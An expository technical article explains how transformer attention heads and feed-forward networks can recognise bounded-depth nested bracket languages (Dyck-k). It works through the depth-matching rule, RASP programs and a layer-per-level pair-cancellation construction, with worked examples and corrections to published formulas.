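# Attention heads that find the nearest unmatched open bracket and check its type

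## Nested brackets and the parts of a transformer

A string of brackets is correctly nested when every open bracket has a later close bracket of its own type and no two pairs cross. Computer code, arithmetic and the clauses of ordinary sentences have this structure. A conventional program checks nesting with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, has no stack but can still check nesting, at least up to a fixed depth. At each position, one component, an attention head, finds the most recent unclosed open bracket. Another, a feed-forward network, then compares bracket types. Researchers have set the weights of such networks by hand and have looked for the same mechanism in networks that learned from examples.

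### The bracket languages

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings. Dyck-k, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is the set of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket. With round and square brackets, k is 2, and three rules produce the whole language: a placeholder X can be replaced with nothing, with `( X ) X`, or with `[ X ] X`. For example, applying the second rule to X and then the third rule to the inner X gives `( [ X ] X ) X`, and erasing the remaining placeholders leaves `([])`. The rules can't produce `([)]`, because the second and third rules each add a matching pair of brackets, and whatever replaces the inner X stays between them.

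Counting each type of bracket separately does not detect incorrect nesting. In `([)]`, the round brackets alone read `()` and the square brackets alone read `[]`, so both pass. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), a survey, lists the strings that pass this weaker test as a separate language, Shuffle-Dyck. With only one type of bracket, it is enough to check that the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. With two or more types, *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) points out, the task requires a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack.

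The depth at position i, written d_i, is the number of open brackets minus the number of close brackets in the first i symbols, ignoring type. It runs 1, 2, 1, 0 along both `([])` and `([)]`, so depth alone does not separate the two strings. Depth measures how much a reader has to remember. Dyck-(k,D) is the set of strings in Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds D. The string `([])` belongs to Dyck-(2,2) but not to Dyck-(2,1), while `()[]()` belongs to both.

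Theorists care about Dyck languages, simple as they are, because Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be made from one by intersecting it with a regular language (one that a finite-state machine can recognise) and then replacing each symbol with a string. Linguists and compiler writers use context-free languages to describe nested phrase structure. A model that cannot handle nested brackets will therefore struggle with many other context-free languages.

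### One pass with a stack

A stack machine reads the string from left to right and pushes each open bracket onto a stack. At each close bracket, it pops the top of the stack, which is the most recent unmatched open bracket, and compares the two brackets' types. It rejects the string if the types differ, if the stack is empty at a close bracket, or if anything remains on the stack at the end.

| Step | Reading `([])` | Stack afterwards | Reading `([)]` | Stack afterwards |
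|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` push | `(` | `(` push | `(` |
| 2 | `[` push | `([` | `[` push | `([` |
| 3 | `]` pops `[`, same type | `(` | `)` pops `[`, types differ | reject |
| 4 | `)` pops `(`, same type | empty, accept | | |

The machine reads only the top of the stack at each step. Entries below it matter only if they later become the top. A network that could find the top of the stack again at every position would therefore not need to keep a stack.

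A recurrent network, the older design for processing text, reads one symbol at a time and can keep something like a stack in its internal state. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer partly so that computers could process all positions of a sequence in parallel. A recurrent layer needs about n sequential steps for n symbols, while a self-attention layer needs a constant number. A self-attention layer does not update a state from one symbol to the next, so it has no running stack to push to or pop from. The model has to compute the top of the stack at each position by attending directly to other positions.

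### Inside a transformer layer

Each symbol enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. Trained models learn these vectors, and the designer of a hand-built network picks them. For the string `([])`, three numbers per position are enough to show how the parts work:

- a type code, 0 for round and 1 for square;
- the openness bit o_j, which is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for a close bracket;
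- the position divided by the length of the string, j/n.

The second symbol, `[`, becomes (1, 1, 0.5). *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) uses the same components, with a longer type code when there are more types. It also adds a start token before the string and an end token after it, and sets the start token's openness bit to 1. This example omits both tokens.

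The third number is a positional encoding. Without one, an unmasked transformer has no information about order. If `([])` and `([)]` were each followed by an end token, the transformer would compute the same output at that token for both, because both strings contain the same four symbols. Vaswani and colleagues encoded positions with sine and cosine waves of many frequencies, and found that learned position vectors worked about equally well for translation.

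An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Position i's score for position j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. The head's output at position i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

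In this example, the head attends from position 3 of `([])`, the bracket `]`, and can attend to positions 1 to 3. The query is (2, 1) at every position, each key consists of the openness bit and j/n, and each value is the type code.

| Position | Symbol | Key | Score | Softmax weight | Hard weight | Uniform weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | (1, 0.25) | 2.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
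| 2 | `[` | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | `]` | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

With softmax, the output is 0.51 + 0.09 = 0.60, a blend of "round" and "square" that is of little use for checking types. Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest score, so the output is exactly 1, the type of the `[` at position 2. Uniform attention gives every visible position the same weight and returns the plain average, 0.67. Setting queries and keys to zero produces uniform attention because it makes all scores equal. Averages of this kind allow a head to count.

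Real transformers use softmax because hard attention is difficult to train by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps. Softmax gets closer to hard attention as the scores are scaled up. Multiplying the scores above by an attention scale of 20 gives 45, 50 and 15, so position 2 gets a weight of 0.993 and the output is 0.993. (Vaswani and colleagues also divide every score by the square root of the key's length, which the example omits because it only changes the scale.) Hard attention is thus an idealisation, though perhaps one close to practice. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, cites studies of trained transformers in which attention often concentrates on one or a few positions.

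The entry j/n in the key is a tie-break term, a small part of the score that grows with position, so that the latest open bracket scores highest. Without it, both open brackets would score 2, and hard attention would need a rule for ties. Theorists have variously taken the leftmost candidate, taken the rightmost, or averaged them all. The tie-break term must stay small enough that no close bracket can outscore an open one merely by coming later. Here it never exceeds 1, while being open adds 2 to the score.

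This toy head finds the latest open bracket, which is the right match for the bracket at position 3 but not for the one at position 4. The `)` at position 4 matches the `(` at position 1, but the head still gives its highest score to the `[` at position 2, which position 3 has already closed. The difficult part of building a bracket checker is finding the latest *unclosed* bracket rather than just the latest open one.

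A mask limits which positions a head can attend to. A future mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their softmax weights zero. This is why position 4 did not appear in the table. Language models that generate text from left to right need a future mask because they must not attend to symbols they have yet to produce. A past mask hides earlier positions instead. Strict versions of either mask also hide the current position. A layer usually runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs.

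The feed-forward network comes after attention. It takes the vector at one position, applies a linear map, replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU), and applies a second linear map. It uses the same weights at every position and moves no information between positions. Its role is to perform logical operations. For two bits a and b, for example, a − ReLU(a − b) equals 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the logical AND. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) show in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a manual of hand-built transformer parts, that a single feed-forward network can compute any Boolean function of a fixed number of bits.

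Two other parts were introduced to aid training but also matter for constructions. One is the residual connection, which adds the input of each attention or feed-forward step to its output, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed. Designers often reserve blank entries in the vector for each layer to fill in, much as a program assigns variables one by one.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, usually followed by a learned rescaling. Without the rescaling, it maps both (3, 1, −3, −1) and (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) to roughly (1.34, 0.45, −1.34, −0.45). It therefore removes a common factor, which helps when a network can compute a quantity only up to an unwanted multiplier. Practical versions add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so they remove the factor only approximately.

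One layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step, with these additions. The original transformer stacked six layers in each of its two halves. The number of layers is fixed in the design and does not grow with the input, whereas the stack machine takes another step for every symbol.

### Recognition and generation

Recognition and generation are two ways to test whether a network has learned a bracket language. In recognition, the network reads a complete string and classifies it as in the language or not, usually from its output at the last position. In generation, it reads a prefix and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, as a language model does.

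Ebrahimi and colleagues use the prefix `[()]([` as an example. In Dyck-2, the next symbol can be `(`, `[` or `]`. It can't be `)` because the nearest unmatched open bracket is square, and the string can't end because two brackets are still open. In Dyck-(2,2), only `]` is allowed because the prefix has already reached the maximum depth of 2.

Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold to define what it means for a network to generate a language. A network generates a language if there is some fixed ε > 0 such that the strings of the language are exactly those in which every symbol has probability at least ε, given the symbols before it. The threshold applies to single symbols because the probability of a whole string shrinks towards zero as strings get longer.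 The same network can generate different languages under different choices of ε. Any generator in this sense can also be used as a recogniser, by running it along the string and checking that each symbol has probability at least ε.

A recogniser compares a close bracket with the stack top just before that bracket, while a generator needs the stack top after the whole prefix to know which close bracket may come next. When the stack is empty, there is no open bracket to find, so the head can attend to a start token instead. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe this token as a way to represent an empty stack.

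### Why the depth has a bound

In an early theoretical result, Hahn proved that transformers of fixed size cannot handle Dyck-2 at every length, under certain assumptions about attention and smoothness. This seemed at odds with transformers being the leading models of human language, which linguists describe with the same kind of nesting. Hahn noted that the limits are asymptotic, so for any fixed maximum length, a large enough transformer can handle Dyck-2. Human language may also use recursion only in restricted ways, because people struggle with deeply nested sentences.

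The sentence "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived late" is grammatical but nearly unreadable. Three subjects come before the first verb, and the verbs then match them in reverse order, as close brackets match open ones: the manager hired, the clerk lost, the letter arrived. Hewitt and colleagues cite corpus studies in which this kind of nesting, called centre-embedding, rarely goes deeper than three levels. They proposed Dyck-(k,D), a language that keeps the nesting but limits its depth to D, though they write the limit as m.

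Capping the depth makes Dyck-(k,D) a regular language, because only finitely many stacks can occur. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of three, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. This is a real concession, because linguists have typically argued that finite-state descriptions miss the generalisations behind syntax, and studying a bounded language does not address that objection. The task is still not trivial, because the cap does not limit length. A string made of a `(`, a thousand copies of `[]` and a `)` never goes deeper than 2, yet the last bracket must match the first across two thousand symbols. Listing the possible stacks is also impractical when there are many bracket types. For 100,000 types and a maximum depth of three, Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a recurrent network with a separate unit for each stack would need about 10^20 units, whereas their own construction, which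 stores the open brackets in compact codes, needs 150.

That result concerned recurrent networks, which maintain a stack as they read. Yao and colleagues built two transformers for the bounded language, one that cancels matched pairs layer by layer and one that finds the top of the stack by its depth.

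## Why the latest open bracket at the current depth is the unmatched one

In any valid prefix, meaning the beginning of some correctly nested string, if the depth d_i at position i is positive, the top of the stack is the latest open bracket whose depth equals the current depth. Formally, it is at the largest position j ≤ i with o_j = 1 and d_j = d_i. Yao and colleagues built their two-layer construction on this rule. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, used it as a guide when they tried to reverse-engineer transformers trained on brackets.

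The string `([]{()})` has three types of bracket and reaches a depth of 3.

| Position | Symbol | Openness bit | Depth | Stack top afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 | `(` at 1 |
| 2 | `[` | 1 | 2 | `[` at 2 |
| 3 | `]` | 0 | 1 | `(` at 1 |
| 4 | `{` | 1 | 2 | `{` at 4 |
| 5 | `(` | 1 | 3 | `(` at 5 |
| 6 | `)` | 0 | 2 | `{` at 4 |
| 7 | `}` | 0 | 1 | `(` at 1 |
| 8 | `)` | 0 | 0 | none |

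After position 6 the depth is 2. Two open brackets so far have that depth, `[` at position 2 and `{` at position 4. The later one, `{`, is the top of the stack.

Dropping any of the three conditions gives a wrong or ambiguous answer at position 6. Without "latest", the `[` at position 2 also qualifies, although the bracket at position 3 has already closed it. Without "open", the rule picks the `)` at position 6 itself, because its depth is 2 and no candidate comes later. Without "same depth", the rule picks the `(` at position 5, the mistake the toy head made earlier. Not every string exposes all of these errors. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) illustrates depth with `([{}])`, where the depths are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Each open bracket in that string has a different depth, so a rule without "latest" would still get every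 position right.

If position i itself holds an open bracket, the rule returns i, since that bracket has just become the stack top. Ebrahimi and colleagues expected the same of a stack-like attention head: open brackets should attend to themselves, and close brackets to whatever is on top after the pop. To compare attention maps with a stack, they wrote a short program that pushes and pops positions and records the top after each symbol. On the example it returns positions 1, 2, 1, 4, 5, 4 and 1, and then no position at all, in agreement with the table. Their program has to go through the string in order. The rule, once the depths are known, needs only the openness bit, depth and position of each candidate, so a network can test all the candidates at once. (Attention scores can combine these three facts, as a later section explains.)

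### Proof of the rule

Depth changes by exactly one at every symbol, so it never skips a value. In a valid prefix, depth is also the number of entries on the stack. An open bracket at position j therefore becomes stack entry number d_j, and the machine pops it when the depth next falls to d_j − 1. *Simple and Efficient Fully-Functional Succinct Trees* (2016), a paper on storing trees compactly as strings of brackets, defines the matching close bracket the same way, as the first later position where the depth is one lower.

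At least one open bracket so far has depth d_i. The depth starts at 0 and is now d_i, which is positive, so at some point it rose from d_i − 1 to d_i. Only an open bracket can raise the depth, and the one that raised it to d_i has depth d_i. Let j be the latest open bracket with depth d_i.

*The bracket at j is still open at i.* Suppose a close bracket after j, and no later than i, had closed it. The depth would then have fallen to d_j − 1. Since d_i equals d_j, a later open bracket, at or before i, must have raised the depth back to d_i. This contradicts the choice of j as the latest open bracket at depth d_i.

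*Every later open bracket has a match by position i.* Let m be the position of an open bracket after j and no later than i. Its depth d_m can't equal d_i, because j is the latest open bracket at that depth. It can't be lower either, because the depth has not fallen below d_j since position j. So d_m is greater than d_i. The depth must therefore fall to d_m − 1 by position i, and the first symbol after m that brings it there closes the bracket at m.

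The bracket at j is thus the most recent one still open, which is by definition the top of the stack. In the example, with i = 6 and j = 4, the depths at positions 4 to 6 are 2, 3, 2. They never fall below 2, so the `{` stays on the stack. The `(` at position 5 has depth 3 and is closed at position 6, where the depth returns to 2.

Because depth changes by one at each step, depth and position are also always both odd or both even. The stack top must therefore lie an even number of positions back, which rules out half of the earlier positions. Friedman and colleagues point out the equivalent fact that the number of symbols between two matching brackets is always even.

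### The shift by one

A network that predicts the next symbol uses d_i, the depth after the current symbol. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), which trains transformers on this kind of prediction, lists the permitted symbols: any open bracket if d_i is below the maximum D, the close bracket that matches the stack top if d_i is positive, and the end token if d_i is zero. With D = 3, any open bracket or `}` can follow position 6 in the example, but only `)` can follow position 5, where the depth has reached its limit.

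Checking a close bracket at position i means finding its partner, which was on top of the stack at position i − 1. The rule therefore applies at i − 1, so the partner is the latest open bracket with depth d_(i-1). This depth equals d_i + 1, because the close bracket lowers the depth by one.

| Close bracket | Depth before it | Its partner | Depth after it | Stack top after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
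| `]` at 3 | 2 | `[` at 2 | 1 | `(` at 1 |
| `)` at 6 | 3 | `(` at 5 | 2 | `{` at 4 |
| `}` at 7 | 2 | `{` at 4 | 1 | `(` at 1 |
| `)` at 8 | 1 | `(` at 1 | 0 | none |

Confusing the two depths causes errors on valid strings. A checker that used d_i at position 7 would compare `}` with the `(` at position 1 and report a mismatch. A predictor that used d_(i-1) after position 6 would find the `(` at position 5, which is already closed, and propose a second `)`.

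The shift takes little extra computation, because a position can work out the previous position's depth from its own depth and openness bit, without attending to that position. Yao and colleagues make this change when they adapt their two-layer construction from generation to recognition, matching each close bracket to the closest earlier open bracket of depth d_(i-1).

Another method compares the depths just outside a pair. *Fully-Functional Static and Dynamic Succinct Trees* (2009), an earlier paper on storing trees as brackets, finds the partner of a close bracket at i as the largest j before i with d_(j-1) = d_i. This needs no separate test for openness, because the depth just before the close bracket is higher than d_i. The last time the depth left the value d_i, it must therefore have gone up, and only an open bracket raises it. According to a footnote, comparing d_j − 1 with d_i instead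 could pick out a close bracket. In the example, that comparison would match the `}` at position 7, which has depth 1, with the `)` at position 6, the latest earlier position with depth 2. Dropping the openness test would not save a transformer much work, however, since computing d_(j-1) from d_j requires the openness bit at position j.

### Why depth can ignore bracket types

The proof doesn't use bracket types, so the pairing depends only on the pattern of open and close symbols. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) say that two brackets "structure-match" if their positions make them partners and "pair-match" if their types go together. In `({]>`, the `{` and the `]` structure-match but do not pair-match.

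A string belongs to Dyck-k if its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero, and if every structure-matched pair is also a pair-match. The strings `([])` and `([)]` have the same depths, so in both, position 1 pairs with position 4 and position 2 with position 3. Both pairs agree in type in `([])` and disagree in `([)]`.

If each type had a separate depth, `([)]` would pass, because position 1 would pair with position 3 and position 2 with position 4. With a single depth for all types, the `)` is compared with the `[` directly before it, and their types don't match.

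Pairing brackets without using their types also suits a transformer, because the attention head can find each partner by depth, which is a single number however many types there are, and leave only the type comparison to the feed-forward network. A type mismatch in one pair does not change how other brackets are paired, so the network can check all pairs at the same time, whereas a stack machine usually stops at the first mismatch. The network needs a separate test for a close bracket with no partner, which makes the depth fall below zero.

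### The empty stack

When the depth is zero, no bracket is open and the rule has no candidate. Every open bracket in a valid prefix has a depth of at least 1, because it raises the depth from zero or more. However, an attention head's weights always sum to 1, so without a suitable target the head would return information about some irrelevant position.

When the depth is zero, the rule returns the start token. This token sits before the string at position 0, with depth 0 and an openness bit of 1, so it is the only open candidate at that depth. The rule returns it after position 8 of the example, and after positions 2 and 4 of `()[]`. At positive depths the start token never interferes, because its depth does not match. When the head finds the start token, the feed-forward network in Yao and colleagues' construction uses its type code as a signal that the end token may come next but a close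 bracket may not.

The counting step in the two-layer construction adds 2o_j − 1 for each symbol, which is +1 for an open bracket and −1 for a close bracket. Because the start token has an openness bit of 1, applying this formula literally would also add 1 for the start token, raising every depth by one, including the token's own. The example's depths would become 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, with the start token at 1. The rule would still work because it depends only on whether two depths are equal, but any comparison with zero or the maximum depth D would have to use 1 or D + 1 instead.

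### The rule as a RASP program

Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for bracket languages in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mimic the parts of a transformer. A "select" operation compares values at every pair of positions and marks each pair true or false, like an attention pattern. An "aggregate" operation averages a value over the marked positions, like the output of a head. Calculations at a single position correspond to the feed-forward network. Their RASP program for several bracket types labels every prefix as balanced, valid but unfinished, or impossible to balance.

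The program first finds the depth at each position by subtracting the number of close brackets up to that position from the number of open brackets, ignoring types. It then adds 1 to the depth of every close bracket, the same shift as before, so that both members of a pair have the same adjusted depth. The program numbers the brackets at each adjusted depth from left to right. The partner of a close bracket is the open bracket with the same adjusted depth and a number one lower.

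| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` | `}` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjusted depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Number at that adjusted depth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Partner of close bracket | | | 2 | | | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The `}` at position 7, for instance, is the fourth bracket at adjusted depth 2, so its partner is the third, the `{` at position 4. This works because open and close brackets alternate at each adjusted depth: a second open bracket can't appear at the same level until the first has closed. (The worked example in the paper, `(())()`, contains a slip. It numbers the last bracket 3, but the program's own code gives 4, which is the number needed to find the right partner.)

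The numbering works around a limit of RASP, whose select operation can mark all the open brackets at the right depth but can't choose the latest. Weiss and colleagues therefore describe a hypothetical operation, `select_best`, which keeps only the marked position with the highest score. With position as the score, a single step finds the partner by selecting the last open bracket that comes before the close bracket and has the same adjusted depth. This matching rule shortens the program from four layers to three. The extra operation is reasonable to allow because attention in a real transformer can favour the highest score, and a tie-break term can make the latest candidate score highest.

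Neither version of the program needs more layers or heads to handle more bracket types. Weiss and colleagues also trained four transformers with three layers and one head per layer on the two-type task, and the best reached a test accuracy of 99.85%. That suggests this size is sufficient, though we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a network uses this lookup.

Turning a RASP program into weights takes more work. When a select operation marks no position, the aggregate operation can return a default value, whereas a real head needs something like the start token to attend to. RASP can also test whether two depths are equal, but an attention score is a dot product, and simply multiplying two depths gives the highest score to the deepest bracket instead of the one at the matching depth.

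## Cancelling matched pairs, one level of nesting per layer

A network can check nesting by repeatedly deleting adjacent matching pairs, without comparing depths. One round of deletion turns `([]{()})` into `({})`, a second leaves `()`, and a third leaves nothing. Every correctly nested string disappears after a number of rounds equal to its maximum depth. The layer-per-level construction of Yao and colleagues does one round per layer. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers recognises Dyck-(k,D) for any number of bracket types k and any depth bound D. The first D layers cancel pairs and the last one collects the results.

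### What each position stores

A transformer can't shorten its input, so the network marks the brackets it has cancelled, and its heads skip them. The vector at each position has five parts:

- the type code t_i, a string of bits that identifies the bracket type or marks the start or end token;
- the openness bit o_i, which is 0 for the end token as well as for close brackets;
- the position i/n;
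- the match bit m_i, which becomes 1 when the bracket cancels against its partner;
- the error bit e_i, which becomes 1 when the bracket meets one of the wrong type.

The first three parts never change. The match and error bits start at 0, and each layer updates them. The vector therefore needs about log k numbers per layer, however long the string is, and about D log k over all the layers. (Yao and colleagues allow exactly log₂ k bits for the type code, rounded up. That is slightly too few when k is a power of two, because no code is left over for the start and end tokens. One or two more bits solve this.)

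The length n includes the start and end tokens. The example string has eight brackets, so n is 10, with the start token at position 0 and the end token at position 9. Yao and colleagues number from 1, which shifts all position values by the same amount and doesn't change how they compare.

### Two searches for the nearest unmatched symbol

Each of the first D layers has three heads. In the identity head, each position attends only to itself and passes its vector on. The left head has a strict future mask, so each position can attend only to earlier ones, and it gives position j the score j/n − m_j. The right head has a strict past mask and uses the score 1 − j/n − m_j. The query is the constant 1 in both, so the score of position j is the same for every query position, and only the mask makes their results differ.

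Because j/n is at least 0 and less than 1, subtracting the match bit leaves unmatched symbols with scores of at least 0 and matched symbols with scores below 0. Even the farthest unmatched symbol therefore scores higher than the nearest matched one. Among unmatched symbols, j/n breaks the tie, so the latest one scores highest. In the right head, the position term has the opposite sign, so the earliest of the later unmatched symbols scores highest.

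The table shows the left head's second-layer scores for the `}` at position 7, after the pairs 2–3 and 5–6 have cancelled.

| Position j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` |
| Match bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score j/10 − m_j | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The head returns the `{` at position 4, which is the right partner. (The start token has a match bit of 1 because of a repair explained below.)

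Neither head tests whether a symbol is open. In the first layer, a search for the nearest unmatched *open* bracket would wrongly pair the `}` at position 7 with the `(` at position 5. The nearest unmatched symbol of any kind is the `)` at position 6. Since that is another close bracket, some symbols between `}` and its partner have not yet cancelled, so `}` cannot be matched until a later layer.

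### Matching, waiting and flagging errors

The feed-forward network receives three vectors: the position's own and those of the nearest unmatched symbols to its left (at position j₁) and right (at position j₂). An open bracket needs a partner to its right, so the network compares it only with the symbol at j₂. It compares a close bracket only with the symbol at j₁. If one of the two symbols is an open bracket and the other a close bracket, the match bit becomes 1 when their types are the same, and the error bit becomes 1 when they differ. If both are open or both are close, nothing changes.

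Written as logic, with s₁ and s₂ equal to 1 when the type code at i equals the one at j₁ or j₂, the updates are:

- new m_i = m_i OR (o_i AND NOT o_j₂ AND s₂) OR (NOT o_i AND o_j₁ AND s₁)
- new e_i = e_i OR (o_i AND NOT o_j₂ AND NOT s₂) OR (NOT o_i AND o_j₁ AND NOT s₁)

A later section builds the gate that compares type codes. The other gates take one or two ReLUs each. NOT x is 1 − x. The AND of n bits is ReLU(their sum − (n − 1)), so the first bracketed term in the match update is ReLU(o_i + (1 − o_j₂) + s₂ − 2). In the first layer, this gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 for the `[` at position 2, which has `]` on its right. For the `(` at position 1, which has `[` on its right, the sum is 1 + 0 + 0 − 2 = −1, so the ReLU gives 0. The OR of several bits is 1 − ReLU(1 − their sum).

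If the nearest unmatched symbol to the right of an open bracket is a close bracket, no unmatched symbol lies between them, so the open bracket is also the nearest unmatched symbol to the left of the close bracket. Both positions therefore compare the same two type codes and change their bits in the same layer, without having to exchange a message.

### The example string, layer by layer

With D = 3, the network processes `([]{()})` in four layers.

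| Layer | Unmatched before the layer | Pairs that cancel | Brackets that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `([]{()})` | 2–3 and 5–6 | 1, 4, 7, 8 |
| 2 | `({})` | 4–7 | 1, 8 |
| 3 | `()` | 1–8 | none |
| 4 | none | collects the bits | none |

The last layer checks for errors and unmatched positions. Its head gives position j the score e_j + 1 − m_j, which is 0 if the position is matched and has no error, and at least 1 otherwise. The end token attends to a highest-scoring position and receives its pair (e_j, m_j), so it receives (0, 1) only if every position is matched and free of errors. A final feed-forward network computes NOT e AND m, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Hard attention suits this step because a single unmatched bracket among thousands determines the output, whereas uniform attention would dilute it to a tiny fraction.

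Yao and colleagues illustrate the possible states with the invalid string `([](])`. In the first layer, the `[` and `]` at positions 2 and 3 match. The `(` at position 4 and the `]` at position 5 are adjacent but have different types, so both get an error bit. The outer brackets at positions 1 and 6 stay unmatched in every layer, because the mismatched pair between them never cancels. A mismatch therefore blocks every pair that encloses it, whereas with the depth matching described in the previous section it affects no other pair. Both methods still reject the string, since one mismatched pair is enough.

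### How the number of layers enforces the bound

A pair with nothing inside it cancels in the first layer, whatever its depth. In the example, pair 2–3 is at depth 2 and pair 5–6 is at depth 3, and both cancel in that layer. A pair that encloses others cancels one layer after the last of them, so an outermost pair takes as many layers to cancel as it has levels of nesting, counting itself. None of the five parts of the vector holds a depth, and no layer computes one.

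The bound D affects only the number of cancelling layers. These layers all have identical weights, so raising D by one adds one more copy of the same layer. With two copies instead of three, the pair 1–8 in the example would still be unmatched at the end, and the last layer would reject the string, which is correct for Dyck-(3,2).

Length, by contrast, costs no layers. The string from the first section with a `(`, a thousand copies of `[]` and a `)` needs only two cancelling layers, because all thousand inner pairs disappear together in the first. (A later section asks whether a network of this kind could manage with fewer layers than D.)

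### Two repairs to the printed rules

The formulas as printed reject some valid strings. Both faults are easy to find by hand and easy to fix.

On `([])` with D = 2, the first layer correctly matches `[` with `]`. The second layer matches `(` with `)`, but the update also runs at `[`, which is already matched. Its right head skips the matched `]` and returns `)`. One symbol is open, the other is close, and their types differ, so the rule sets the error bit of `[`. The `]` gets an error bit from `(` in the same way, and the last layer rejects the string. The error update should apply only to unmatched symbols, so each of its two new terms needs the additional condition NOT m_i. The match update doesn't need it, because a match bit of 1 stays at 1.

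The second fault shows up in `()` with D = 1. The single cancelling layer matches the two brackets. The start token has `(` as its nearest symbol on the right, and both count as open, so nothing happens. The end token and the `)` both count as close. Both tokens therefore reach the last layer with a match bit of 0, score 1 there, and cause a rejection. More cancelling layers would not help, because the start and end tokens would then meet each other and, having different type codes, record an error. The simplest repair is to start their match bits at 1. The last layer could also ignore the two tokens. (Giving them a shared type code would let them cancel like an outermost pair, but a string of depth D would then need another layer.)

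The version in the conference proceedings has the same two faults and also a misprint. Yao and colleagues swap s₁ and s₂ in the updates, so the update for an open bracket would test the openness of the symbol on its right but the type of the symbol on its left. Under that rule even `()` fails in the first layer, because the update compares the type of `(` with the start token's. The subscripts are correct in the preprint.

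With the two repairs, the network accepts exactly the strings of Dyck-(k,D). If a string is valid and no deeper than D, the brackets remaining after each layer still form a correctly nested string, so any open bracket directly followed by a close bracket has the same type as that close bracket. No error occurs, and all the brackets cancel within D layers. Conversely, if the network accepts a string, every bracket has cancelled against one of its own type with nothing unmatched in between, so no two pairs cross. Since all the brackets cancelled within D layers, the string is no deeper than D.

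If every symbol to the left of an unmatched close bracket has already cancelled, the left head has no unmatched candidate and returns the symbol directly before the bracket. The close bracket still cannot match an open bracket that already has a partner, because the close bracket would have been that open bracket's nearest unmatched symbol on the right, and the two would have cancelled each other. If the string begins with a close bracket, the head returns the start token, whose type differs from every bracket's, and the network records an error. The same argument applies in mirror image to the right head.

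The argument also implies that the error bit is redundant after the repairs. Two brackets that clash never cancel, so their match bits stay at 0 and the last layer rejects the string whether or not it reads the error bits.

### Finding the stack top, and using softmax

The recogniser pairs up brackets without computing the stack top of a prefix. To find the stack top for generation, Yao and colleagues append a special token whose left head searches for the nearest unmatched symbol. Once every completed pair has cancelled, only open brackets remain, and the nearest one is the stack top. For the prefix `([]{()`, the first layer cancels the pairs at positions 2–3 and 5–6, and in the second layer the token's head returns the `{` at position 4.

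This variant has D layers rather than D + 1. If at least one bracket is open, the completed pairs after it can be at most D − 1 levels deep, so they have all cancelled by the time the last layer runs. Unlike the recogniser, this network needs the depth, because it must not propose an open bracket when the depth is already D. The formulas add a counter to track depth, but it increases only when the special token has the same type code as a bracket. This never happens, so the counter would need a separate fix.

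The right head also makes generation less efficient. The match bit of an open bracket depends on later symbols, so the network has to reprocess the whole prefix after each new symbol. An ordinary language model masks future positions in every layer, so it can reuse its earlier results.

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues explain how to replace hard attention with softmax. Two adjacent unmatched brackets differ in score by 1/n, so the attention scale has to grow with n, the length of the string. In the example the difference is 0.1, and a scale of 100 reduces the weight on the second-highest-scoring bracket to e^(−10), or about 0.00005, of the weight on the highest. At n = 1,000 the difference is 0.001, and the same ratio requires a scale of 10,000. Yao and colleagues use a scale on the order of n log(nD) and round the weights to multiples of a small fraction of 1/n.

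### A network for one bracket type and depth two

*The Transformer Cookbook* works through a similar, smaller construction for Dyck-(1,2). Yang and colleagues use a vector of five numbers: +1 for an open bracket or −1 for a close bracket, an "active bit" that starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the bracket cancels, two blank entries, and the position i/n. The active bit is the match bit reversed. There is no error bit, and type errors are impossible with a single bracket type.

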